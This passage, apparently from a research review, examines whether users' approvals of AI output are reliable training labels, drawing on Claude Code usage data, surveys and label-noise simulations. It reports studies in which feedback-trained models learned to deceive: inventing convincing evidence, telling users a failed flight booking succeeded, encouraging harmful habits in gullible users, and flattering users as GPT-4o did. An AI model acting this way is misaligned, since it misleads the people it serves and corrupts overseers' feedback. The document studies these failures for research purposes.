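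The experiment used only ten tables, so each of these rates is based on very few examples, and one unusually difficult table could change them a lot. No group worked without suggestions, so it isn't clear whether annotators deferred to the AI on questions about rules or just didn't understand the rules. The results for one table suggest that they often didn't understand. The AI's suggestion was correct, but seeing why required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of annotators marked it as correct. Deference and ignorance have the same effect on the labels but need different remedies, because an annotator who doesn't know the rule won't find the error by looking longer.

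Suggestions may also make people's mistakes more alike. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Fort and Sagot, which found that annotators working from a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors, while unaided annotators made more random ones. A majority vote among annotators would therefore correct fewer of their mistakes when they work from suggestions.

Anthropic's counts are a further sign that misses are not random. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 137 of these, or 14.6%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, the testers refused six, or 5.2%. If these 116 had been no harder for people to catch than the rest, the testers would have refused about 16. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

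In this experiment, people were worst at catching the commands that the classifier had missed. This matters to developers who combine user approvals with an automatic grader's verdicts, perhaps hoping that each will catch what the other misses. The effect here was small because the testers caught so little anyway. 110 commands got past both, compared with about 100 if the misses had been unrelated.

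Users can also miss an error because it agrees with what they already think. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to improve two machine learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a different chatbot for each program, both built on the same language model. One had instructions to agree with the user's ideas even when they were wrong, while the other tended to correct them.

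The students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot. With the agreeable one they achieved 4.8%, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone. They brought similar numbers of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar extent. But they spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the correcting one.

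One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem that the program didn't have. The chatbot agreed that the problem existed and supplied irrelevant code, which also failed to run. The student spent several rounds trying to fix the error without asking whether the code was needed. The student later explained, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

Another student made the opposite mistake. The correcting chatbot warned the student that a model was overfitting, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its training examples that wouldn't help with new ones. The student didn't believe the warning, ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. If used as a training label, that rating would have marked a correct answer as bad.

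Bo and colleagues designed the experiment to bring out this effect. They chose novices, had them write down their ideas about the program before starting, and encouraged them to begin with these ideas rather than open questions. In pilot tests with open questions, the two chatbots had behaved much alike. The difference would presumably be smaller for an expert with fewer mistaken ideas, or for a user who just asks what is wrong with the code. The problem also occurs in chatbots without special instructions. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of novices doing similar debugging work with ordinary ChatGPT, found no outlandish flattery, but ChatGPT was not firm about correcting their mistaken ideas.

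It is less clear whether fluent or confident wording by itself helps errors get past reviewers, because none of these experiments showed people the same error in both confident and hesitant wording. Rani and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people defer more to an AI because its answers looked more authoritative, and others in which a photograph that proved nothing made a statement seem more true. Both suggest that presentation can make people more likely to accept an answer without making the answer better. But some students in Bo and colleagues' study had learned from everyday use to treat an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that a chatbot might be wrong.

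That experience did not help most of them in the experiment. Of the 24 students, 17 (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other, and on average they rated the two as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. If these ratings had been used as rewards in training, they would have given little advantage to the chatbot that led to much better programs. The students did think that their program had improved more with the correcting chatbot, so asking users how their work turned out may produce better labels than asking what they thought of the assistant.

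## What usage records and surveys show about approvals

Companies that run AI products have records of millions of decisions by people doing their own work, but they seldom know which of the approved outputs were right. Surveys seldom show this either, and they also depend on people describing their own habits accurately.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users of Claude Code's manual mode accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%. The company attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue" and suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

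Users may well approve commands without looking, but the approval rate can't establish that, because most commands in a coding session are harmless. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9% of prompts, and a user who never looks will approve 100%. If dangerous commands are that rare, an approval rate of 97% is lower than perfect vigilance would produce, so most refusals must have had some other reason, such as a safe command that the user didn't want.

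The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% is more suggestive, but Anthropic does not give the number of prompts or the period behind either figure, and it released better models in between. Users were also changing which commands produced a prompt. If someone refuses three commands in 100 and then sets a rule that lets 50 of the harmless ones run without asking, they will refuse three in 50, or 6%. Rules like this should have raised the refusal rate. Its fall could mean that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, that users paid less attention, or that different people were answering the prompts.

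Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. They reject permission prompts less often, which Anthropic takes as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to object to than a single prompt. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan containing a step she objects to, she will reject 39% of 16-step plans without paying any more attention to each step.

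The developer can infer from a rejected plan that the user wanted something else, but can learn little from an approval about whether the finished code will work, since nobody has written it yet.

### Permission given in advance

Many users have stopped answering some permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

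A standing permission lets the commands it covers run without a prompt, so the user has no chance to check them there. If a developer counted each of these commands as approved, the labels would contain every error the model made in them, except those the user reported later.

A user who skips the permission prompt may still check the result by reading the changed files and running the tests, then restore an earlier version if something is wrong. According to Anthropic's engineering post, many users set up broad permission rules for convenience. Letting a command run is different from judging that it did the right thing, so even careful answers to permission prompts would be weak labels for correctness.

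Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier handles most approvals. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because Anthropic examined only flagged sessions, the figures don't show how common such harm is overall.

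Even Anthropic's test of the classifier depends partly on what people noticed. One test set contains 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, taken from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the problem was discovered later. The classifier let 17% of them through, and Anthropic concedes that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The test set includes no unauthorised actions that went unnoticed, and the miss rate for those could be quite different.

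### From approving steps to interrupting them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work done from the user's message until the agent stops.

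Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may be better at judging when that is necessary. On this view, auto-approval doesn't mean that users are neglecting supervision.

A rough calculation shows that experienced users could be objecting about as often as new users, but at a different point. Suppose a manually approved turn contains five approval prompts, the user refuses 3% of them, and refusals don't count as interruptions. About 14% of these turns would then include a refusal. With the shares of auto-approval and interruption that Anthropic reports, new users would object in some way in about 16% of turns and experienced users in about 17%.

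Alternatively, experienced users may check less, and interrupt more only because more goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the analysis, points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps run without interrupting. Whether that is too many depends on how many of those steps contained errors, which Anthropic did not measure. The table shows three invented users who all fit the reported interruption rates. It assumes, for simplicity, that people interrupt only when something has gone wrong.

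| User | Failures per 100 turns | Interruptions | Catch rate | Failures that look like successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Experienced, watching more closely | 10 | 9 | 90% | 1 |
| Experienced, doing harder tasks and watching less closely | 30 | 9 | 30% | 21 |

The two experienced users interrupt equally often, but one leaves 21 times as many wrong labels as the other. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions.

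An interruption is useful to a developer because it usually marks a problem that someone noticed, though it doesn't always mark a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step alone, and in 5%, the user had changed their mind about the task. A developer who treated every interruption as a failure would therefore mislabel at least some good work.

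Interruptions are also weak evidence of when a mistake happened. If an agent misreads a file at its third step and the user notices at the eighth, the log contains several uninterrupted steps that were already going wrong. A user who had to approve each step would have had a chance to reject the third. Moving from approval to monitoring could therefore make training labels less precise even if users remained just as attentive.

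Anthropic found a related pattern among companies that build their own agents on its models through its public API. Claude again did the classifying, and saw some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single actions by the agent, such as editing a file) on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. It was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes saw involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. But customers may also review the finished work somewhere Anthropic can't see. The figures suggest that people are less involved in the individual steps of the work where errors are probably hardest to spot. They don't show that anyone's supervision declined, because they compare different tasks rather than earlier and later use.

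### What users keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people object to AI output far more often than they interrupt it. The paper covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers on public projects who chose to share their logs. They interrupted their coding agents in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A developer who counted only interruptions would miss about nine in ten objections.

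The programmers also discarded much of the code the agents wrote. Only 59.4% of it ended up in a commit, a set of changes saved to the project's history. However, these programmers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions, and may have been more careful than most.

The share of code that users keep is an obvious approval signal, and Baumann and colleagues had a partial check on it. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of security weakness, on the project before and after each commit. They compared the results across ways of working, including "vibe coding", in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code.

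Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code when vibe coding, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But vibe coding introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per committed line as code that users and the agent wrote together, and about 3.8 times as many as code that people wrote alone. A reward based on how much code survives would favour the sessions with the least secure results.

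Baumann and colleagues are cautious about why people keep more code when vibe coding. The agent's output may suit their needs better, or they may examine it less. The projects may differ too, since someone building a weekend prototype has less reason to worry about security than someone handling payments. The scan covers only the code that users committed, so we don't know how many weaknesses were in the code they discarded and can't work out what share they caught.

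Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% by late summer, so this kind of approval is becoming more common. People also don't always keep what they first accept. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work for an hour each. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 29.4% of their actions involving a language model. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but it suggests that developers often change their minds.

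### Trust, or something else

Anthropic suggests that auto-approval rises because users build up trust over hundreds of sessions, but several other things could also explain the increase.

The users with 750 sessions in Anthropic's auto-approval figures are a different group from the new users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would show how much each of them changed.

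The product's default also affects approval records. Claude Code started everyone in manual mode, so a user who had always wanted auto-approval would appear to grow more trusting when she found the setting. Now that auto mode is becoming the default, a classifier will approve actions for more new users, whether or not they trust the agent.

Models have also improved. In an interview published by the programmer Simon Willison, a member of the Claude Code team recalls reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" when the product first came out and often saying no. With each new generation of models, the team could delegate more. Less checking may be appropriate if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

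Anthropic's figures for its own staff seem to support this. Between August and December 2025, their success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, or by about two-fifths. But what this implies about checking depends on the starting point, which Anthropic does not give. If success rose from 45% to 90%, failures fell by about four-fifths, so staff were intervening more often per failure. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only a ninth, and staff were letting more of them pass. (This treats the hardest tasks as typical of all sessions, which they probably aren't.)

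The work people do with Claude Code has also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. A programmer can often confirm that a bug is gone by running the program, but a wrong figure in a report causes no visible failure. Even users who checked as carefully in April as in October might have caught fewer errors, because more of their work had errors that are hard to see.

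That analysis also shows how easily user approval can become part of a measure of success. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the work after a session, so it had a model judge success from the transcript. The strictest measure required firm evidence, such as a commit, a passing test or an explicit statement from the user that the result was good. In sessions that produced code, managers scored slightly higher on this measure than software engineers. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to say when they get what they asked for. If a user approved work that contained an error and thanked the model, such a measure could count the session as a success.

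To separate these explanations, a study would need to follow the same users for months, assign their default settings at random, and keep the model and type of task constant for part of the time. Experts would also need to check a random sample of the outputs that users approved to establish the true error rate. Companies could do this with their existing data and users, though the expert checks would be expensive.

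### Ratings from real conversations

Giving a thumbs-up is a more explicit approval than keeping a line of code, but people can give one to a response that misleads them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Examples include a chatbot that confirms someone's theory of being persecuted, or writes all of someone's romantic messages.

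Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A developer who trained on the raw ratings would reward such conversations slightly more than ordinary ones.

The ratings differed more when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. They were still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, for instance by sending a message it had written and then saying "it wasn't me".

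This is what one would expect if people give low ratings to the failures they notice and high ratings to those they miss. But part of the contrast comes from the method. Sharma and colleagues often identified the second kind of harm by the user's expressions of regret, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up, whereas someone who has come to believe a falsehood has no reason to complain.

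The ratings are also limited evidence about checking. Each covers a whole conversation, and only users who chose to rate are included. We don't know how the same users would have rated a better answer. A conversation with the potential to mislead may also contain no factual error. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often responses were disempowering. The bias in the raw ratings therefore did not carry over strongly to that model, at least on the 360 artificial prompts in the test.

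Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possibility they suggest is that as models improve, fewer people leave a rating because of a basic failure, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback. The same shift could make approvals in general less informative about errors, even if each user judged every answer as before.

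### What people say about their checking

Surveys can cover checks that logs don't record. In October 2025 Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers and had used AI at work. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives their responses to the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it".

| Response | Share |
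|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

Sonar's headline finding is that only 48% of respondents always check their code. That is a fair reading of "always", but the 27% who somewhat agree presumably check most of the time, and someone who disagrees may still check half of her code. The question also doesn't define a check, so someone who glances at the changes could give the same answer as someone who tests them for an hour. People probably overstate their diligence, too. For example, the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through, but might well have described themselves as careful.

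Only 4% of the same respondents completely agreed that AI code is functionally correct, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". So at least some people who doubt the code don't always check it before committing it. This fits poorly with the idea that people stop checking because they have come to believe the machine is right. The effort of checking may be part of the reason, since 38% said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. Sonar ran the survey once, so we can't tell from it whether these people used to check more.

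Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) examine the link between confidence and checking more directly in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks these participants had done with it. For each task, participants answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically, and rated their confidence from one to five on questions such as "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?"

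Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report it for tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely where they were confident in their own ability. These are correlations between answers in the same survey, and participants may have had more confidence in the AI on easy tasks that need little checking. Critical thinking also included activities other than checking, such as writing a better prompt. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing an answer with outside sources.

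General trust in AI, unlike confidence in the AI on a particular task, did not reliably predict critical thinking. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) uses this result to argue that the effect of confidence depends on what a person is confident about. Pooled experiments by Sato and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which trust in a machine's performance went with less monitoring but other kinds of trust did not. A developer who wants to know which approvals to doubt may therefore learn more by asking users how much they trust the AI on a specific task than how much they trust AI in general.

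People who doubted that they could evaluate the AI's output reported less critical thinking than those who were confident that they could, although the doubters had the most reason to seek another source or a second opinion. If people behave as they report, their approvals will be least reliable on tasks they give to an AI because they don't know how to do them.

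## What models learn from approved errors in simulations and training runs

Even if users approve many errors, training on those approvals may do little harm. No study found so far has measured, in one deployed system, whether users check less, whether the errors they miss are systematic, and whether training on the resulting labels does harm. Researchers have mostly tested the last question separately, using deliberately corrupted labels, simulated users or small models.

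### Wrong labels that agree with each other

The same number of wrong labels can do very different amounts of harm. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested this on Laya, a small model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. After training on 2,818 examples with their original labels, Laya answered 86.9% of 1,065 test questions correctly.

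Khan and Misri then retrained the model with some of the labels replaced. In some runs, the new label was picked at random from the other options. In another, it was always the wrong option that models trained on the original labels were most likely to choose. For instance, messages about logging in got the label for messages about passwords. Replacing 20% of the labels at random reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing 20% with the most likely wrong option reduced it by 7.4 points.

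Random mistakes are spread across the wrong options. With 12 options and 20% of the labels wrong, each wrong option gets less than 2% of the labels, too few to outweigh the right one. If all the mistakes go to the same option, it gets the full 20%, and the model has a consistent pattern to learn. More data can make up for either kind of noise, but consistent mistakes require much more. Khan and Misri roughly estimate that the 2,818 examples with random noise were as useful as about 1,098 clean ones, while those with the easily confused labels were as useful as only about 455.

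A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, so they also estimated the effect of that lower noise rate by interpolating linearly between their results. Random noise at that rate would reduce accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Confusion between similar options would reduce it by about 1.3 points, raising Laya's error rate from 13.1% to 14.4%. For comparison, 3.7% of the approvals in the later period of the worked example were wrong.

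These estimates are rough because each noisy result comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also used the test questions to identify easily confused options, which may exaggerate the harm. All of the messages and labels came from language models, and Khan and Misri rule out conclusions about human labels. Approved errors would also differ because Khan and Misri changed labels on randomly selected examples, including easy ones, whereas users can approve errors only where the model has made them.

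Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, studied label noise that varies from example to example. They distorted small pictures, for example with fog or blur, and four image classifiers then classified each one. They used the answer of one classifier, picked at random, as the label. They compared the results with an existing benchmark in which error-prone classifiers label undistorted pictures.

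Both kinds of noise did about the same harm when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, but their effects differed when nearly half were wrong. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on undistorted pictures with each set of labels. Co-Teaching and DivideMix are training methods that try to identify wrong labels and reduce their influence.

| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
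|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Pictures with little contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Pictures with random speckling | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

Both methods assume that wrong labels are harder for a model to learn than right ones. The distortions undermined this assumption by making many of the mistakes alike, and a model can learn such a pattern as easily as a correct one. Speckling, for example, raised the share of pictures that the classifiers labeled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label showed a frog.

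A method that detects wrong labels by looking for examples to which the model assigns a low probability would probably tend to miss approved errors. The model produced the approved output itself, so it already gives that output a fairly high probability.

The overall noise rate among approvals may be far below the level at which Islam and colleagues saw a difference. But it could be much higher for particular kinds of output. In the example of bugs an assistant can't fix, every approval of a false fix is a wrong label.

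### Predictions of death that come true

The simulation closest to approved errors is in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which used records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died, to train models that predict death. In its scenario, the model sometimes predicts death for a patient who would survive with treatment. If the doctor believes the prediction, the patient gets palliative care and dies, which makes the prediction look correct in the record.

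The simulation has four steps:

1. Train a model on accurate records, and set its threshold so that it wrongly predicts death for 20% of survivors.
2. Apply the model to a new batch of patients. Where it wrongly predicts death, change the recorded outcome to death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model.
3. Retrain the model with the new records, and reset the threshold so that the false-alarm rate on the accumulated records is 20% again.
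4. Measure the false-alarm rate on separate, accurate records, and return to step 2.

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 100 of them would die under any treatment. The model has a false-alarm rate of 20%, so it wrongly predicts death for 180 of the other 900. If doctors trust it completely, the records will show 280 deaths, nearly two-thirds of them among patients who could have lived. The retrained model learns that patients like these die, and resetting the threshold doesn't correct this because the false alarms appear in the records as correct predictions.

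When users trusted the model completely, the false-alarm rate grew with each update and showed no sign of coming under control. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) retrained every year on the new records did worse than one not retrained after 1997. When the records were accurate, yearly retraining worked much better than no retraining.

In another test, false alarms increased while a common measure of accuracy stayed about the same. This measure is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. It changed little because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order but put the cut-off in the wrong place. The mathematics of class-conditional noise predicts the same pattern. A developer who only tested whether a model ranks good outputs above bad ones could miss this kind of damage.

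False alarms rose fastest when each update trained the models on only the latest batch of records, and most slowly when the original, accurate records stayed in the training data. Developers would presumably get some protection by keeping reliably labeled examples in their own training data.

Trust in this simulation is the share of false alarms that doctors accept, or one minus their catch rate. Adam and colleagues tried fixed levels of trust from 50% to 90% and found that sceptical doctors could slow the rise in false alarms considerably. In another version, trust equals one minus the model's previous false-alarm rate, so doctors check more as the model gets worse, which is the opposite of complacency.

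That adjustment slowed the rise for one type of model but not for the random forest, whose threshold climbed quickly on the contaminated records. The higher threshold reduced its false alarms on the original records. This was the only run in which the simulated doctors' trust grew, and it grew because they judged the model by those records, which gave a misleading measure of its errors, even though it was not getting better on new patients.

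Real doctors would have less reliable evidence, because their own decisions would change the outcomes they see. Suppose they begin with 80% trust. They follow 144 of the 180 false alarms, and those patients die as predicted. The other 36 are the only recorded false alarms among 756 survivors, so the model's false-alarm rate appears to be 4.8% instead of 20%. If the doctors adjust to that figure, their trust rises to 95%, and after another 1,000 patients to almost 99%, even if the model has not changed.

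Most AI products should be less dangerous in this respect. A patient's death makes a false prediction come true, whereas a bug is still a bug after a programmer approves it and may be found later. The simulation also has a much higher share of wrong labels, 18% in its example with complete trust, compared with less than 4% in the worked example of approvals. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. On a simpler, artificial dataset, the models got worse at first but recovered as accurate examples accumulated.

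### When feedback leaves a model stable

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) found a much milder effect when image classifiers learned partly from their own labels. The first classifier learned from 50,000 correctly labeled pictures, half of them of dogs. In each of 90 rounds, the dataset grew by 5,000 pictures, some with correct labels and the rest labeled by the current classifier. A new classifier learned from the whole dataset each round.

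When classifiers supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures they called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over the 90 rounds, and accuracy improved by 1.6 points. When they supplied half, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy improved by 2.4. Accuracy improved in both cases because the benefit of the extra data outweighed the harm from the wrong labels.

Taori and Hashimoto attribute this stability to how closely a model's answers match the proportions in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of hospital pictures are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely answer will call everyone a nurse. If its labels go into the next training set, the share of doctors in the data will shrink with every round. A model that answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time will make more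 mistakes, but the proportions in the data will stay the same.

They turn this into a mathematical guarantee. Let *m* be the number of examples that people label in each round and *k* the number that the model labels. Let δ be the largest gap that training can introduce between a proportion in the data and the same proportion in the model's answers. However many rounds there are, the model's answers will then differ from the true proportion by at most

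δ(*m* + *k*) / *m*.

The limit is five times δ if the model supplies 80% of the new labels and twice δ if it supplies half. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger and that the mix of pictures stays the same.

When δ is large, the guarantee places no useful limit on drift. In a second task, models identified who was doing what in a picture. For one group of activities, 70% of the people in the data were women, but the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 percentage points and the model supplying 80% of the labels, the formula allows the answers to drift by 100 points. After 16 rounds, the model answered "female" 97% of the time. Even when people labeled half of the new pictures, the figure reached 95%.

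The way a language model picked its words had a similar effect. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks in generated text as a sign of repetition. Over 13 rounds, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model drew words at random according to their probability. It rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for the most probable text, which exceeded the formula's limit.

An unchecked approval is similar to a label from the model, so *k* grows relative to *m* when users check less. If every check supplies a correct label and every unchecked approval repeats the model's answer, the limit is 1.25 times δ when users check 80% of outputs and 3.3 times δ when they check 30%. By this calculation, even fairly inattentive users could keep a well-behaved model stable.

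User approvals probably don't meet the conditions of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, in which people label a random sample of pictures, including some that the model gets wrong. Users who check only the outputs that look odd will provide few correct labels for errors that look normal.

Approvals also determine which outputs stay in the training data, whereas these experiments keep every picture. This selection can change even a model that reproduces its training data perfectly, as when approved false fixes displaced admissions of failure.

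### Language models that learn what people accept

In 2024, two groups tested what language models learn from human approval. Both used models that are small and weak by current standards, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether training on human judgments, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers harder to catch. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer about a text and ten for each program.

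The question-answering model's reward came from one of two reward models. The first was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the second on votes from a public website where users compare chatbots. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so a program received the reward if it passed its two simplest tests. This imitated a quick human check, since people in a pilot study had mostly tested programs with two or three simple cases.

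Training raised the approval rate of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed their accuracy. People also accepted more of the wrong answers. The table compares acceptance rates on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
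| Questions about a text | Public votes on chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward model, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

The judges' catch rate fell after training because each check was less likely to find the error, not because they checked less. They used the full three minutes for the answers about texts both before and after training. For the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

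In a real product, users could check less often while training makes errors harder to find, and the two effects would multiply. Suppose users check 80% of programs and find 70% of the errors in those they check, so they catch 56% of all errors. If they check only 30% of programs, they catch 21%. If training also reduces their chance of finding an error when they check to 52%, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, they catch about 16%.

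The trained question-answering model wrote more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote less readable code, so the judges had to rely on their own tests, and some of the wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The version from before training passed 58.3% but often failed the first test a judge wrote.

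When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that training on shallow checks can produce errors that pass those checks. However, it didn't train models on approvals from users whose attention had declined.

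Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users who cannot see the error or are easily influenced. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes outputs with good ratings more likely and those with bad ratings less likely. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training several times.

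In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. A user who believes the booking succeeded and presses thumbs-up has approved an error they couldn't have caught by reading the conversation more carefully.

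In another scenario, users ask a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, such as drug use. Some users, whose background descriptions suggest they are gullible or dependent on the chatbot, give it good ratings when it encourages the habit. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

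A model might similarly learn to recognise users who don't check. For example, it could write careful code for programmers who mention their tests and give everyone else code that only looks right. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but the training would reward it if users revealed whether they check code and those who don't check approved code that only looks right.

The main limitation is that the researchers designed the users' reactions. They acknowledge that the ratings are not representative of real feedback and that one of their four scenarios is unrealistic. The experiment shows what models can learn from such ratings but does not measure how often real users give them.

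Evidence from real users came a year later, when OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

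OpenAI released the new version after automated evaluations looked good and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

In this episode, thumbs-up data helped shift a widely used model towards flattery. The episode isn't evidence that users had started to check less, since people who enjoyed the praise could see exactly what they were rating. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings.

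### Learning from complaints

The best evidence that user feedback can improve a model comes from *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026). The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, collected 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant. A language model then judged what each of the engineers' messages implied about the assistant's previous turn. It had to quote evidence from the message and choose "neutral" if the message was ambiguous.

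Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied engineers usually just moved on to the next task. If the team had counted every message without a complaint as approval, the positive share would have been about 80%.

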